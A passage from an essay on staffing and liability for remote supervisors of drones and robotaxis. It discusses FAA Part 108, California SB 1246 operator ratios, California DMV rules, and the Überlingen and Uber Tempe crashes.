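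DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that the proposal would move most responsibility from pilots to companies, which would have to ensure that staff are qualified and fit for duty. But each company would also have to appoint an operations supervisor. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA's description of this person as "directly responsible for and the final authority" over the safe operation of all the company's drones. Elish criticised almost the same wording in the rule for pilots, but here it would apply to a whole fleet.

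The wording would be fair if the operations supervisor could reduce the number of flights or call in more staff. If the company's managers set those numbers, the wording would let them blame the supervisor. The final rule was due by April 2026, but Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under federal review on 3 December.

### California's search for a ratio

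California came close to setting a minimum number of remote operators for driverless taxis. State Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote Senate Bill 1246, said in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that he wanted remote operators "at the right ratio". An early version of the bill, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. An amendment changed this to one for every five, according to a later analysis by the Legislature.

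These ratios are far stricter than current practice. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, the size of Waymo's, would need 1,000 people on duty at one person to three vehicles, or 600 at one to five. Waymo has about 70 worldwide. The bill would have covered only its vehicles in California, but staffing there would still have had to rise many times over.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* lists the ratio among the bill's "arbitrary and prescriptive mandates". The criticism is partly right. A fixed ratio is the same whether cars need help every ten minutes or once a day, so a company that improves its software can't save on staff. But a ratio is easy to check, and it limits waits in an emergency. If every car in a fleet needed a minute of help at once, the last car would wait about 2 minutes with one person for every three cars,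 and about 42 minutes at Waymo's ratio of one to 43.

The governor signed a version without a ratio, judging by the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This may do little to prevent overload, because if a session begins only when an agent answers, a company with few agents has few sessions at once and needs little capacity, however many cars are waiting.

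The law does more about incidents on the street. Companies must send a local technician as soon as they learn of a crash, and report response times every quarter. The amended bill had required technicians to arrive within 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. Timely-response capacity uses the same combination of a share and a deadline, which lets each company work out how many people it needs. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to issue guidelines on reasonable response times. Cities and counties can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

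The California DMV's own rules, adopted in April 2026, concentrate on qualifications. They distinguish a remote assistant, who gives a vehicle advice or a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers or brakes it in real time. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (California DMV, 2026), in a late draft, requires companies to describe how they assign people to remote driving and how they will prevent fatigue. Remote drivers need a licence, a clean record and training for each type of task. An official could use these descriptions to question an unrealistic workload, but the passage does not set a maximum workload.

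The DMV's rules set deadlines for emergencies. Companies must respond within 30 seconds when police, firefighters or other emergency officials call, which would have helped the San Francisco dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. When officials order driverless cars out of an area, companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Neither deadline applies to requests for help from the cars. When a car commits a moving violation, police can also send a notice to the company, which is the organisation that chose the staffing.

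### Cases in which the load was at issue

A clear case comes from air traffic control. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A Swiss controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the warning system. German investigators found that his employer, Skyguide, had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees.

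The court held people responsible for the conditions in which the controller worked. It never had to decide whether the controller was also guilty, because a man who had lost his family in the crash killed him in 2004. The managers were also in a worse position than many fleet operators, because they had tolerated a practice that left one person doing the work of two.

The best-known prosecution of someone supervising an automated car had a different result. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The previous year, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, who had to watch both the road and the screen. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber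 would probably not be at fault. The driver, who was still waiting to hear whether she would be charged when Elish wrote, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

The driver had only one car to supervise, and police found evidence that she had been streaming a television programme. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she can't claim she was unable to. But it is hard to stay attentive during long hours of watching a car that rarely needs help, and Uber had designed the job. Its decision to remove the second person deserved as much scrutiny as her conduct.

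With robotaxis, regulators have mostly acted against companies. In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban concerned the vehicles, not the workload of the people who assist them. Senator Markey's inquiry did ask about those people, but the companies withheld their request rates, so he could not establish whether any of the workers had too many cars.
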